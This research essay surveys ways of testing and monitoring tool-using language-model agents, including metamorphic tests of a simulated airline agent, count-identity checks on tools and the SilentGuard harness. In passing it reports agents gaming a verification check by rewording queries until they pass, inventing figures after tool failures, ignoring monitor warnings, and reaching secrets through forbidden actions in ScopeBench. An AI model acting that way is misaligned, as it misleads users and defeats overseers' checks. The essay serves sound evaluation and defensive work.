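Some rules are too vague to turn into a predicate without first choosing an interpretation. The confirmation rule is one of the clearer rules in the airline's policy, yet the share of writes by the Gemma agent without gates that violate it is 66.3% if each write needs its own "yes" and 36.8% if one "yes" can cover a batch. The rule also requires the agent to list the details of an action before asking for confirmation, which Yu and colleagues' program doesn't check.

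*Sapien* sends conditions like these to a language model that classifies a single point. *Think Before You Act* (2026) similarly combines executable checks with a model's verdict, which must reach a set probability. Both approaches cover more of the policy, but the model's classifications can have the same kinds of errors as an LLM judge's.

Detecting violations of broad rules can depend mostly on a judge. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether agents stay within a permitted scope while they try to recover a secret string. A program that checks the submitted result missed 331 runs that a judge classified as violations. Searching the tool results for the string would have caught 46 of these, in which the agent obtained the string through a forbidden action but never submitted it. For the other 285, the judge's verdict is the only evidence of a violation.

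A customer's intent usually isn't in the database either. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks a banking agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the recipient's account number appears only in that file. Yu and colleagues' gate allows payments only to accounts that the user has named or that appear in past transactions, so it blocks this one. That protects the user if an attacker has changed the account number in the file, but it also stops the legitimate payment. In variant D, by contrast, the gate allows a cancellation that the customer didn't want.

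Other facts exist but never reach the records. In the full airline policy, insurance covers cancellations for health or weather reasons. A gate can check that the ticket is insured, but the database has no field showing whether the customer is ill. An airline could require a medical certificate, which would give the gate something to check but create more work for honest customers.

Finally, staff also follow unwritten rules. An experienced employee might hesitate to cancel one leg of a family's trip without asking about the others, even if the policy doesn't cover it. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect violations of these rules, and suggest learning them from examples of experts' work.

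## Metamorphic tests of the agent

A policy check needs a rule that a program or a judge can apply to one run. Metamorphic testing can be used when a tester doesn't know the right result of a request but knows how the result should respond to a change. For example, the outcome of a cancellation request should stay the same if the customer words it differently, but should change if the ticket is no longer insured. The tester runs the agent on two or more related inputs and compares the results, using these expectations as the oracle. The method therefore tests how the agent behaves and doesn't grade runs that customers have already had.

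### The sine of 12

Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, introduce the idea with a program that computes sines. It returns −0.5365 for sin(12), and the tester has nothing to compare this with. But sin(*x*) = sin(π − *x*) for every *x*, so the tester can also run the program on π − 12. Apart from rounding, the two results must match. The example contains all the parts of a metamorphic test:

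- The source input is the one the tester starts with, here *x*₁ = 12.
- The follow-up input is the one the tester derives from it, here *x*₂ = π − 12.
- The input relation links the inputs: *x*₂ = π − *x*₁.
- The output relation links the results: *f*(*x*₁) = *f*(*x*₂).

A metamorphic relation is the claim that whenever a program's inputs are related in a specified way, its outputs are also related in a specified way. The output relation doesn't have to be an equality. For example, adding a keyword to a search should never increase the number of results. This is also a useful check on an agent's live tool calls. A metamorphic relation must involve more than one input, so checking that every sine lies between −1 and 1 is useful but isn't a metamorphic test.

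Chen, Cheung and Yiu introduced the method in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998) to learn more from tests that a program had already passed. They assumed that the program still had a fault and designed the follow-up input to expose it. In one example, a program searches the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 by repeatedly halving it, but a mistake makes it skip an element whenever it moves to the right half. It finds 25 in the correct position, but only by coincidence, like the cancellation in variant C. Searching for the two neighbours, 18 and 40, exposes the fault.

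### What a violation proves

Let *f* be the function the programmer was supposed to implement and *P* the program. If *P* is correct, it gives the same results as *f*, so every relation that holds for *f* also holds for *P*. A violation therefore proves that *P* is wrong on at least one of the inputs, but it doesn't show which one.

The proof works only if the relation holds for *f*. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2018), a review of the field, defines a metamorphic relation as a necessary property, one that follows logically from the function. A tester who misremembers the formula as sin(*x*) = sin(2π − *x*) will reject a correct program, because the sine of 12 is about −0.54 and the sine of 2π − 12 is about +0.54.

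A program can satisfy a relation and still be wrong. A sine program that returns 0 for every input satisfies both sin(*x*) = sin(π − *x*) and sin(−*x*) = −sin(*x*). Testing a deterministic program against a true relation produces no false alarms, but it can miss any number of failures. Adding more relations leaves fewer ways for a faulty program to pass.

### How close a few relations come to an oracle

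Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014), in *How Effectively Does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, measured this on five Java programs, whose tasks included multiplying sparse matrices and packing items into knapsacks. Students new to the method had three hours of training, then up to 90 minutes per program to write down relations. Their trainers discarded 11 invalid relations and kept 99.

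A tool then planted one fault at a time, which produced 4,733 faulty versions of the programs. The researchers compared the relations with two kinds of random testing. One had no oracle, so it detected a fault only if the program crashed. The other used the correct program as a full oracle. Their measure of how well a set of relations imitates the oracle is

*M* = (*m* − *c*) / (*o* − *c*)

where *m*, *c* and *o* are the numbers of faulty versions detected by the relations, by crashes alone and by the oracle. If crashes revealed 20 faulty versions, the oracle 90 and the relations 76, *M* would be 56/70, or 0.8.

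Of the 99 relations, 55 scored at least 0.5 on their own and 19 scored at least 0.9. Together, the relations for each program scored above 0.95. On three programs they scored above 1, which is possible because the follow-up inputs included tests that the random set lacked. The relations also exposed three real faults in the published code of two programs. According to the 2018 review by Chen and colleagues, an average of three to six diverse relations per program was enough to reveal at least 90% of the faults that an oracle could detect.

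These results may not apply to agents. The programs were deterministic, and their specifications were precise enough for a trainer to recognise an invalid relation in under a minute. The study also counted a faulty version as detected if any of up to 1,000 tests exposed it, so its results give little evidence of recall on individual wrong outputs.

### Two relations for the airline

Two correct runs of an agent rarely contain the same words or even the same steps. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) proposes "action metamorphic relations", which compare the end states of the environment instead. (The title page is dated January 2025, but the paper came out a year later.) For the airline, the tester would compare the two final databases, ignoring fields that always differ.

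The first relation is that paraphrasing the request must not change the final state. The source input is the customer's request and the database. The follow-up input is a paraphrase of that request and the same database. If the agent cancels the ticket in one run and refuses in the other, at least one run is wrong.

The second relation keeps the customer's words and changes the record. The September ticket is insured in the source input but not in the follow-up input, and in both the customer says it is insured. The agent's decision on the cancellation must change, because the policy depends on the record, not on what the customer says.

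The table applies both relations to the four variants, assuming that the agent and the tools make the same mistake every time.

| Variant | Paraphrase the request | Change the ticket's insurance field |
|---|---|---|
| A: trusts the customer, ticket uninsured | Satisfied: cancelled both times | Violated: cancelled both times |
| B: claims a cancellation it never made | Satisfied: active both times | Violated: active both times |
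| C: trusts the customer, ticket insured | Satisfied: cancelled both times | Violated: cancelled both times |
| D: lookup tool returns the June booking | Satisfied: June cancelled both times | Violated: June cancelled both times |

An agent that always breaks the same rule passes every paraphrase test. If a tester reworded the request in variant A a hundred times, the agent would cancel the uninsured ticket every time. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, describes the same weakness in tests of factual answers. If a model gives the same false answer to every wording of a question, its answers are consistent and the test misses the error.

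Changing the record exposes variant C because the follow-up run is variant A. The agent skips the lookup again, but the ticket is now uninsured, so the mistake shows in the database. The metamorphic test needs only a fact that should affect the agent's decision, whereas Rabinovich and colleagues' search for missing lookups needs a transcript and guard functions. It also works for flight status, membership tier or any other field that the policy depends on.

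Variant D fails the second relation because the agent never sees the September booking, so changing that booking doesn't affect what the agent does. If the tester changed the June booking's insurance instead, the agent would respond to the change and satisfy the relation, even though it is working on the wrong trip.

The second relation holds only when insurance is the only possible ground for cancelling, so the tester has to choose bookings that meet this condition. If the customer booked that morning, for example, the benchmark's full policy allows the cancellation with or without insurance, so an agent that cancels both tickets is right and the violation is a false alarm.

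"The decision must change" is also a weak requirement. An agent that applied the rule backwards, refusing insured customers and cancelling for uninsured ones, would satisfy it. The tester could catch this agent by requiring a cancellation when the ticket is insured and a refusal when it isn't. But those are two ordinary tests with known answers, and to write them the tester must know what the policy requires in each case, while the weaker relation can be written knowing only that insurance affects the decision.

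Some relations for agents are inequalities. If the airline gives higher membership tiers at least as many free bags as lower ones, moving a customer up a tier must never raise the baggage fee. A tester can check this without working out the correct fee for either tier.

Metamorphic relations can also expose runs that reach the goal inefficiently. Zheng and colleagues describe NoD-DGMT, which tests agents in a simulated home. It changes positions, actions, conditions or scenes, and reports a violation if the agent then finds a more efficient route than its original plan. The original run completed the task, so a check of the outcome alone would have accepted it.

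### When the agent's behaviour varies

Unlike the sine program, an agent can give different results on the same input, such as canceling a ticket in one run and refusing in the next. If it handles a request correctly 90% of the time, one of two independent runs will be right and the other wrong in 18% of cases (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), even if the wording of the request has no effect.

If the policy allows only one outcome, a mismatch between the outcomes of the original request and its paraphrase proves that at least one of the two runs was wrong. But it is weak evidence that the paraphrase caused the mistake, because repeated runs of the original request might also have produced different outcomes. To find out whether the wording matters, the tester has to run each version several times and compare the error rates.

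Suppose the agent succeeds in 9 of 10 runs with the original wording and 6 of 10 with the paraphrase. Fisher's exact test takes the 15 successes as given and calculates how often chance alone would divide them between the two groups at least this unevenly. The two-sided *p*-value is about 0.30, so a split like this would occur in roughly three out of ten such experiments even if the wording made no difference. (Without known answers, the tester can count how often the ticket ends up cancelled and run the same test.)

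*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a testing framework that gives one of three verdicts: pass, fail or inconclusive. In its simplest form, the tester sets a required success rate, runs the agent *n* times and calculates a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the required rate and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

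In Bhardwaj's example, the required success rate is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of its runs. The lower end of the interval is about 79% after 50 runs and about 83% after 100, so the verdict is inconclusive both times. After 200 runs, the lower end is just above 85%, and the agent passes. An ordinary test suite would have reported a pass or a fail after the first run.

A second rule compares two sets of runs. Bhardwaj uses it to detect whether a new version of an agent is worse than the old one, but it can also compare two wordings. The verdict is "fail" if the difference is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. It is "pass" if the difference isn't significant and there were enough runs to detect one that matters. The comparison of 9 with 6 successes in 10 runs is inconclusive. For a 90% chance of detecting a drop from 90% to 60% with a one-sided test at the 5% level,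 Bhardwaj's formula gives

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.3² ≈ 31.4

or 32 runs of each wording. A drop from 90% to 80% would take 215 runs of each. At the $5 to $15 that Bhardwaj estimates for a complex run with a leading model, those 430 runs would cost between about $2,000 and $6,500 for one request and one paraphrase. *AgentAssay* reduces the number partly by checking the evidence after every run and stopping as soon as it is strong enough.

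A test that changes the record needs far fewer runs, because a good agent's results should then differ as much as possible. If the agent cancels the insured ticket in all 5 runs and the uninsured one in none of 5, the *p*-value is below 0.01. An agent that trusts the customer will cancel in all 10 runs, and each cancellation of the uninsured ticket is itself a policy violation.

*AgentAssay* includes four families of relations for agents. Some involve changing the order of the tools or documents the agent receives, which shouldn't affect the result. Others involve adding noise to the input or replacing one agent in a chain with an equivalent one. The fourth family includes requirements such as returning valid JSON. By the 2018 review's definition, the JSON requirement isn't a metamorphic relation because it involves only one input. Another relation, that a harder task should not receive a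 higher confidence score, is plausible but doesn't follow from what the agent is supposed to do, so a violation alone doesn't prove that the agent is faulty.

Bhardwaj finds such imperfect relations useful for comparing versions of an agent. If one version rarely violates a relation and the next violates it much more often, something has changed, even if some of the violations are false alarms. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, similarly recommends choosing five to ten relations for a system, running them whenever the model or prompt changes, and tracking the violation rate over time.

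### Tests that act need a copy of the environment

Unlike a sine program, the airline agent can have side effects when it runs, such as cancelling a real ticket. The source run can also affect the follow-up run. If the source run cancels the September booking, the follow-up run starts with that booking already cancelled. The agent will probably tell the customer so and stop, and the comparison will show a difference that the wording did not cause. In 1998, Chen and colleagues ruled out tests that modify a production database but allowed them during development.

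The tester therefore needs a copy of the environment that can be reset. Before each run, the harness restores the same saved state and, for the second relation, changes the one field under test. The copy must also intercept emails, payments and calls to outside services.

The simulated customer is harder to hold constant than the database because it responds to the agent's questions, which may differ between the two runs. The tester can still give the customer the same opening message, the same facts and the same claims to make, such as having insurance, in both runs.

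Bhardwaj suggests checking some relations on recorded production runs, which avoids running the agent again or changing anything. This works if the records contain related requests. They may well include two customers who asked for the same thing in different words, but they will rarely include two bookings that differ only in the insurance field.

An operator with a copy available could also test live requests. The agent would handle the customer's request in one copy and a paraphrase of it in another, and the harness would carry out the result only if the end states matched. This would at least double the computation for each request. It would also miss the consistent mistakes in the table above, since they satisfy the paraphrase relation.

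### How much paraphrasing hurts agents

Gupta ran agents on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. The benchmark's lightest perturbations replace words with synonyms, change date formats and reorder the constraints. The next level also paraphrases the request, adds irrelevant details and has the user correct something partway through.

Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate fell from 96.9% on the original requests to 88.1% at the second perturbation level, and GPT-4o's fell from 95.0% to 88.8%. Each rate covers 160 runs, which include two agent designs, runs with and without injected tool faults, and two trials per configuration. Gemini failed in 5 runs with the original wording and 19 with the perturbed wording.

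Chance alone would rarely produce such a difference if the runs were independent, but the 160 runs come from only 20 tasks, with eight runs each. Two tasks that always failed after perturbation would explain more than the entire drop. Both models are old, and newer ones may handle paraphrases better.

The experiment measured how brittle the agents are, not how well a metamorphic test detects failures. Gupta graded every run against a known answer, such as a particular flight with the status "confirmed" and the right passenger. Even the paper's formal relation compares these grades, requiring that both runs reach the goal or neither does. Two runs that book different wrong flights would satisfy it. A tester without known answers would compare the databases directly and notice that those two runs disagree.

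### False alarms and missed failures in language models

The most detailed evidence on errors in such tests comes from language models without tools. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 relations from earlier papers and ran 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2. The four tasks were answering questions about a text, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming the relation between two people or things. Of about 560,000 tests, 18% violated the relation. In one violation, a paraphrase changed GPT-4's verdict on whether one sentence followed from another, so the tester could see that something was wrong without knowing the right verdict.

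Cho and colleagues then checked a sample of violations by hand. The results show that 62% were real faults and about 38% were false alarms, although the paper's introduction could be read as saying that about 60% were false alarms. The introduction gives the sample size as 937, as does Terragni's later article, while the results section gives 967. The sample contained equal numbers from each combination of model, task and relation, so 38% isn't the share of false alarms among all violations. Individual relations had much higher or lower shares of false alarms, and earlier studies of language software reported shares between 0% and 57%.

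The most common cause of false alarms was a change to the input that altered its meaning too much or too little. One relation requires the same answer after a misspelling, but the program turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile. Zheng and colleagues cite a study that found the same problem in code, with many publicly shared, supposedly harmless program transformations that change what the program does. For an agent, a paraphrase might drop the date of a trip, or turn a request to cancel into a question about whether cancelling is possible. The original and the paraphrase should then lead to different end states, and someone has to read the paraphrase to find that out.

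Other false alarms came from comparing outputs. A program that scored the similarity of two texts sometimes failed to match two answers that both meant "unknown". It also treated "son" and "successor" as conflicting descriptions of Charles II's relation to Charles I, though both are right. Comparing end states avoids the first problem, because a ticket's status either is "cancelled" or isn't. Cho and colleagues found no false alarms of this kind in the task with only three possible verdicts. But the second problem remains if a request has several good outcomes. A customer who asks for any morning flight may get the 8 a.m. flight in one run and the 9 a.m. in the other.

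Repeating a test doesn't remove the false alarms. Cho and colleagues reran all 99,099 tests that had initially failed, for a total of ten runs each, and 28% of them failed every time. In the hand-checked sample, 21% of the real faults appeared in all ten runs, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by a bad change to the input. A paraphrase that changes the meaning of a request changes it in every run, so a persistent failure is not necessarily a real fault.

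The datasets came with correct answers, so Cho and colleagues could also compare the violations with the actual errors in the source outputs. The shares below are rounded.

| | Relation satisfied | Relation violated |
|---|---|---|
| Source output correct | 53% | 11% |
| Source output wrong | 27% | 10% |

The relations flagged 27% of wrong source outputs overall, and 19% for GPT-4, which violated the relations least often. They also flagged 17% of correct source outputs. Some of those violations are useful because the follow-up output was wrong, but a violation was only very weak evidence that a particular answer was wrong. Cho and colleagues suggest that a wrong source output often leads to a similarly wrong follow-up output, which is also the weakness of the paraphrase relation.

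These figures look far worse than the near-perfect scores on the Java programs partly because the two studies measured different things. The Java study measured whether any of many tests exposed a planted fault, while this table shows how many individual wrong answers violated a relation. Most of the language relations also required the answer to stay the same, so a model could satisfy them by repeating its mistake.

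### No measured recall for agents

A brief literature search found no study that measures what share of silent agent failures metamorphic tests catch. Zheng and colleagues describe none among the agent studies they survey, and Terragni lists new metamorphic relations for agents as an open problem. *AgentAssay* reports 86% power to detect changes in an agent's behaviour between versions, using a method that compares patterns such as which tools the agent uses and how many steps it takes. This figure doesn't measure the share of failures caught, because an agent can break the same rule in both versions.

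Metamon, which Zheng and colleagues include in their survey, provides a somewhat closer figure. It uses a language model to find places where a program's documentation contradicts its behaviour, and checks the model's answers by rephrasing each question as its logical counterpart. On 9,482 pairs of documentation and tests, it had a precision of 72% and a recall of 48%.

The simulated airline would be a good place to measure recall for agents, because it can be reset and its records are easy to edit. Its correct outcomes are also known, so a researcher could hide those outcomes from the metamorphic tests and later use them to count the failures the tests missed. Recall would need to be measured separately for paraphrase tests and tests that change a record, because the recall of paraphrase tests depends on how many of the agent's failures are inconsistent across wordings.

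## Checking what tools return

Metamorphic relations can also test the agent's tools. Reading from a database doesn't change it, so the harness can send related queries to the live service during a run, without needing a copy of the environment. These checks address variant D, where the lookup tool ignored the date and the agent cancelled the wrong trip. The agent reasoned correctly from the record it received, so a more capable model that trusted the same record would make the same mistake.

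In variant D, the harness could catch the fault by comparing the returned booking's date with the date the agent asked for, but many responses contain nothing to compare. For *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent four versions of a search to a commercial service that finds people by job and employer. The service's own terms are "vp" for vice presidents and "51,200" for companies with 51 to 200 employees.

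| Job level | Company size | People found |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | left out | 160,884 |

All four responses had the usual success code and no error. One count was zero because the service doesn't recognise "vice_president", not because no such people exist. When the company size contained a hyphen, the service dropped that filter and counted vice presidents at companies of every size. An agent can't detect the dropped filter from that response alone, because the number is plausible and in the right format, and a correct answer could look the same. Detecting it requires comparing the result with that of another query, here the one without a company size.

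### How often tools fail silently

Li and colleagues sent altered calls to live services from 27 vendors to find out what predicts a silent failure. The main factor was whether the tool's schema, its machine-readable description, stated the rule that a call broke. When it did, none of the 111 bad calls failed silently. When the rule appeared only in a sentence of the documentation, 44 of 61 did. The calls went through a gateway that checks them against the schema, and it rejected 110 of the 111 before they reached the vendor. But a gateway can't enforce a sentence, and only 15% of the 721,320 parameters in a public collection of API descriptions had any constraint that a program could check. (An API is the interface through which programs use a service. The company that runs the gateway is affiliated with the researchers.)

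Agents rarely noticed these failures. In 94 runs that ended with an empty result, the agent tried another value in 11 and never found one that worked. In 41% of the runs it told the user that nothing matched, and in 12% it invented a figure. Better documentation prevented the problem. One filter had 18 known values, but its description gave only one as an example, and the models chose an unaccepted value in all 88 attempts. After the schema listed the values, the models made no such errors in 89 attempts.

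*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested 15 public research APIs with requests that contained plausible mistakes. Ten ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count. The largest error was at ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, which returned a count of 2,921,148 instead of 4,225. Some APIs also ignored a misspelled filter value or returned fewer records than requested without warning. In total, 11 of the 15 had at least one silent fault.

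That figure is the share of APIs in which a plausible mistake can trigger a fault, so the share of ordinary calls that fail may be much lower. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) confirmed 91 silent failures in 198 test cases on 15 biology tools, but they wrote the cases to reproduce suspected faults, so ordinary calls to these tools may also fail less often. Most of the failures came from the API (52) or from the code connecting it to the agent (25), and missing data was the most common problem.

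### Splitting a query to test it

Database developers face the same difficulty, because a database that leaves out a row still returns a normal-looking result. *Finding Bugs in Database Systems via Query Partitioning* (Rigger and Su, 2020) describes a method that splits a query into three using a condition *p*. One query returns the rows where *p* is true, another the rows where *p* is false, and the third the rows where *p* is unknown because a value is missing. If the combined results don't match the result of the original query, the database has a bug. The method found 175 bugs in widely used databases such as MySQL and SQLite, including 77 that produced wrong results without a crash or an error.

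Dip and colleagues use a two-way split to check an agent's count queries. Let *F* be the agent's list of conditions, *C* the last condition, and *F*′ the list without *C*. If *N* is the count that the tool returns, a correct tool satisfies

*N*(*F*) + *N*(*F*′ and not *C*) = *N*(*F*′)

Suppose an airline has 400 bookings, of which 200 are insured. 120 of the 400 are for September, and 45 of those are insured. The agent queries a tool for the number of insured September bookings. The harness then queries it for the number of uninsured September bookings and the total number of September bookings. The table shows the counts from a correct tool and four faulty ones.

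| Tool's behaviour | September, insured | September, not insured | Sum | All September | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45 | 75 | 120 | 120 | Holds |
| Ignores the insurance condition | 120 | 120 | 240 | 120 | Broken |
| Replaces "and" with "or" | 275 | 245 | 520 | 120 | Broken |
| Adds one to every count | 46 | 76 | 122 | 121 | Broken |
| Reads "insured" as "has any paid extra" | 60 | 60 | 120 | 120 | Holds |

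When the tool ignores the insurance condition, the sum is 240 instead of 120. The harness can detect that something is wrong without having the right answer, 45.

The tool that confuses insurance with paid extras passes the check, although its answer of 60 is wrong. Any condition divides the September bookings into those that meet it and those that don't, so the two counts add up to 120 even if the tool consistently uses the wrong condition. Dip and colleagues confirmed this with a tool that also accepts longer values that start with the requested one. They also built an API that adjusts its answers to keep the identity true, and the check caught only 2.8% of them.

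When a query has three conditions, the harness repeats the test for each one, which takes two extra queries per condition. If it tested only the last condition, it would miss a tool that ignores the first, because the tool would ignore it in all three queries and the counts would still add up.

The check can also raise false alarms. If five September bookings have a blank insurance field and the tool counts them as neither insured nor uninsured, the two counts add up to 115 instead of 120. Rigger and Su's separate query for unknown values would account for the missing five, but Dip and colleagues don't use it. Live data can also change between queries. Li and colleagues once got 3,216,043 records and then 3,216,042 two calls later. As with any metamorphic relation, a violation doesn't show which result is wrong. For example, a tool that can't process "not" breaks the identity even if it answered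 the agent's own query correctly.

Other kinds of query need other checks. When a tool returns a list of records, the harness can test whether each record meets the filter, which would catch variant D. This test can't detect matching records that the tool left out. To check a single filter, the harness can change its value and see whether the result changes. This value swap caught 26 of the 28 ignored filter names in the public APIs. It is less reliable when results are small, because two values can easily give the same count. Li and colleagues found nine filters that seemed to have no effect, but considered the evidence conclusive for only two, both with results of more than 246 million rows. The other seven results had 2 to 50 rows.

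### Evidence, permission and enforcement

Dip and colleagues' system, SilentGuard, runs these checks in the harness. If a result fails one of the exact checks, such as the count identity, the harness repeats the call once. If the new result also fails, the harness removes the value and notifies the agent that the value couldn't be verified. The harness also rejects a final answer that contains an unverified count. After two rejections, it returns a final answer stating that the count cannot be determined.

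The main experiment used 36 questions about a catalog of 400 synthetic records, such as how many tumour samples had passed quality control. The catalog returned only a count, so agents couldn't inspect the records. The researchers built six faults into it, such as dropping the last condition of a query or never reporting more than five matches. Each fault occurred on every call, and the catalog still returned a success code. Seven open models answered each question twice under each fault and twice without one, and the researchers graded each answer as correct, wrong or unknown.

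SilentGuard reduced wrong answers under faults from 74.0% to 1.7% on open models, while accuracy without faults stayed at 84.9%. On three frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, it reduced wrong answers from 70.2% to 0.5%.

| Condition | Evidence from extra queries | Who decides | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | No | Agent | 74.0% |
| Prompt that urges caution and allows "unknown" | No | Agent | 73.3% |
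| Judge gives advice | No | Agent | 71.7% |
| Judge's verdict blocks the result | No | Harness | 70.8% |
| Judge gives advice | Yes | Agent | 71.2% |
| Judge's verdict blocks the result | Yes | Harness | 6.1% |
| Warning | Yes | Agent | 70.1% |
| Warning, with "unknown" allowed | Yes | Agent | 18.2% |
| SilentGuard | Yes | Harness | 1.7% |

A judge without the extra counts has the same problem as one that reads only the transcript, because a wrong count looks like a right one. Allowing the judge to block made almost no difference. Prompting the agent to be more careful didn't help much either. A checklist in the style of *Tools Fail* (2024), an early study of whether models notice wrong tool outputs, left 72.3% of answers wrong.

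With the extra counts, the judge flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs, but its warnings reduced the rate of wrong answers by less than three percentage points. In 77.4% of the flagged runs, the agent reported the flagged count anyway. Still, agents' stated confidence averaged 0.43 after a warning, compared with 1.00 in runs without a fault, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. The questions asked for a count, which may have encouraged agents to give a number even when they doubted it.

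Explicitly allowing agents to answer "unknown" reduced the rate of wrong answers after a warning to 18.2%, but the rate ranged from 0% to 59% across models. With SilentGuard, no open model exceeded 4%. SilentGuard combines enforcement with the checklist, the repeated call and messages telling the agent that it may answer "unknown", so this result doesn't isolate the effect of enforcement.

Removing the suspect number also matters. In another version, the harness accepted only verified counts but left the failed count visible, and 8.8% of answers were wrong. About half of the wrong answers came from agents that kept changing the query until it passed the check, then reported the resulting count even though the new query answered a different question.

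### Monitors that only advise the agent

A monitor that only warns the agent can have a high detection rate and still prevent few wrong answers. An operator therefore has to measure both how often the monitor is right and what the agent does after a warning. In variant D, an agent warned about the date filter can still cancel the June trip. If the harness withheld the June booking instead, a gate that requires a successful lookup before any write could stop the cancellation.

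Withholding a value also turns a silent fault into a visible one, which agents handle better. In an experiment with six models and 1,920 trials, *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) found that agents recognised a problem 91.3% of the time when a tool returned an error, but only 58.8% of the time when it returned a wrong value in the right format. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials that had none. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) similarly found that whether agents invent a value after a tool fails depends almost entirely on whether the response signals the failure. According to *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), fabrication begins when an agent first accepts faulty data, before it retries anything or drifts from its goal.

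How well a warning works also depends on the model. In Dip and colleagues' experiment, a warning lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of wrong answers from 89.4% to 11.3%, but it lowered Terra's only from 62.3% to 53.9%, and Luna's rose from 59.0% to 63.2%. With the warning, the three models' average accuracy on runs without faults also fell, from 92.1% to 71.8%. It is hard to find out why, because the experiment ran on a company's internal platform and the researchers can't release the logs.

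### Abstaining instead of recovering

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mainly by withholding answers. Under faults, the open models answered "unknown" 95.8% of the time, and their correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Some of those correct answers were lost to the fault in which the catalog ignores "not", which can break the harness's queries while leaving the agent's count correct. If a quarter of tasks had faults, agents with SilentGuard would answer 67% of all tasks, and 3.3% of those answers would be wrong. Without a guard, they would answer 90%, and 24.6% of those answers would be wrong. Which is better depends on how harmful a wrong number is compared with no number.

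The 1.7% applies only to faults that the researchers knew about when they designed the system. They later wrote six new faults and ran the harness on them without a model. Wrong answers fell from 61.1% to 24.5%, and correct answers fell from 38.9% to 19.0%. All 53 remaining wrong answers came from two faults that can leave the identity true. One matched words by their stems, and the other counted some records twice.

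Letting the harness repair results was riskier. Another version recalculated a failed count by a different route and released the new count if that route passed its own check. On the same new faults, it returned more correct counts than SilentGuard (79 versus 41) but also more wrong ones (102 versus 53). It marked 49 of its wrong counts as verified.

Agents did recover on real APIs, but not because of the count identity. Dip and colleagues gave the open models documentation for nine public APIs in which they had changed one filter name. Wrong answers fell from 89.8% without a guard to 21.3% with SilentGuard, and correct answers rose from 3.5% to 69.5%. A much simpler check did as well alone, with 21.0% wrong and 70.8% correct. Before a request is sent, it rejects any parameter that isn't in the API's published list and shows the agent the allowed ones so it can correct its query. With the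 right documentation, unguarded agents were correct 92.1% of the time.

The parameter check can't detect a bad value for a valid parameter. When the documentation for iNaturalist, a database of wildlife observations, gave the wrong date format, every answer was wrong with this check alone. SilentGuard's value swap reduced wrong answers to 20.0%, but only 2.9% of answers were correct and most of the rest were "unknown". The parameter check also can't inspect filters inside a longer search string. The gene database run by NCBI, a US biomedical agency, uses such strings, and 57% of answers based on it were still wrong with SilentGuard.

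Checking the tool also can't reveal that the agent sent it the wrong request. Dip and colleagues replayed 60 wrong answers from APIs that use search strings and found that the count identity would have caught only 8. In 38 cases it held because the agent had written a different query from the one needed, and the API answered that query consistently. Li and colleagues describe a similar problem with a car-sales service whose documentation listed only "used" and "new", although the service also accepted "cpo" for certified pre-owned cars. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models requested "used" in all 23 attempts and got plausible but wrong results. Catching such errors requires comparing the request with what the user wanted.

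### Rules learned from clean runs

Some tools' results can't be checked exactly. Dip and colleagues found that in 13 public APIs, all 43 search and list operations allowed an exact check, but only 5 of 16 lookups by ID did. For the others, an operator can learn rules from earlier runs. The best-known program for this is Daikon, described in *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007). An invariant is a property that always holds at some point in a program, such as a value staying within a range or never being zero. Daikon generates many possible invariants from fixed templates and discards any that a run of the program contradicts.

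A surviving property may hold only because the runs didn't include a counterexample. In *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection*, Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg (2026) examined 50 of Daikon's invariants by hand and judged 38 (76%) not generally valid. They judged 9 of 50 (18%) not generally valid for their own system, in which a language model proposes invariants after reading the code. An invalid invariant raises a false alarm only when a good run breaks it, so these percentages are not false alarm rates.

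*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) applies the same idea to tool results. Its program requires at least three clean examples, with no exceptions, before accepting the rule that a number is positive, and two before accepting the rule that a returned field equals the value in the request. The second rule could catch variant D, where the tool returns a June date for a September request. But the program would have discarded that rule if the tool had ignored the date in one of the supposedly clean runs. A rule that ticket prices are positive would also raise a false alarm at the first free ticket.

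On one benchmark, the learned rules flagged 79.6% of faulty tool results and 1.39% of good ones. At that rate, a run with 20 good results would have about a 24% chance of at least one false alarm, if false alarms were independent. Panthi and Abdelfattah also had someone who hadn't seen the rules write faults based on a published list of production incidents. The rules caught about 46% of these. They did well on structured values (25 of 30 in one set of runs) but poorly on errors within text (6 of 27).

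An ignored filter is even harder for such rules to catch, because the wrong count is usually a positive number in the expected format. In Dip and colleagues' catalog, the learned rules fired on 3.5% of faulty runs and 6.2% of clean ones. SilentGuard withholds a result that breaks a learned rule only if the rule's estimated false alarm rate is at most 1%. The estimate is 1/(*n* + 2) for a rule that held on *n* clean examples, so a rule needs at least 98 examples to qualify. No learned rule in the experiments had more than 52, so SilentGuard only warned the agent when a result broke a learned rule.

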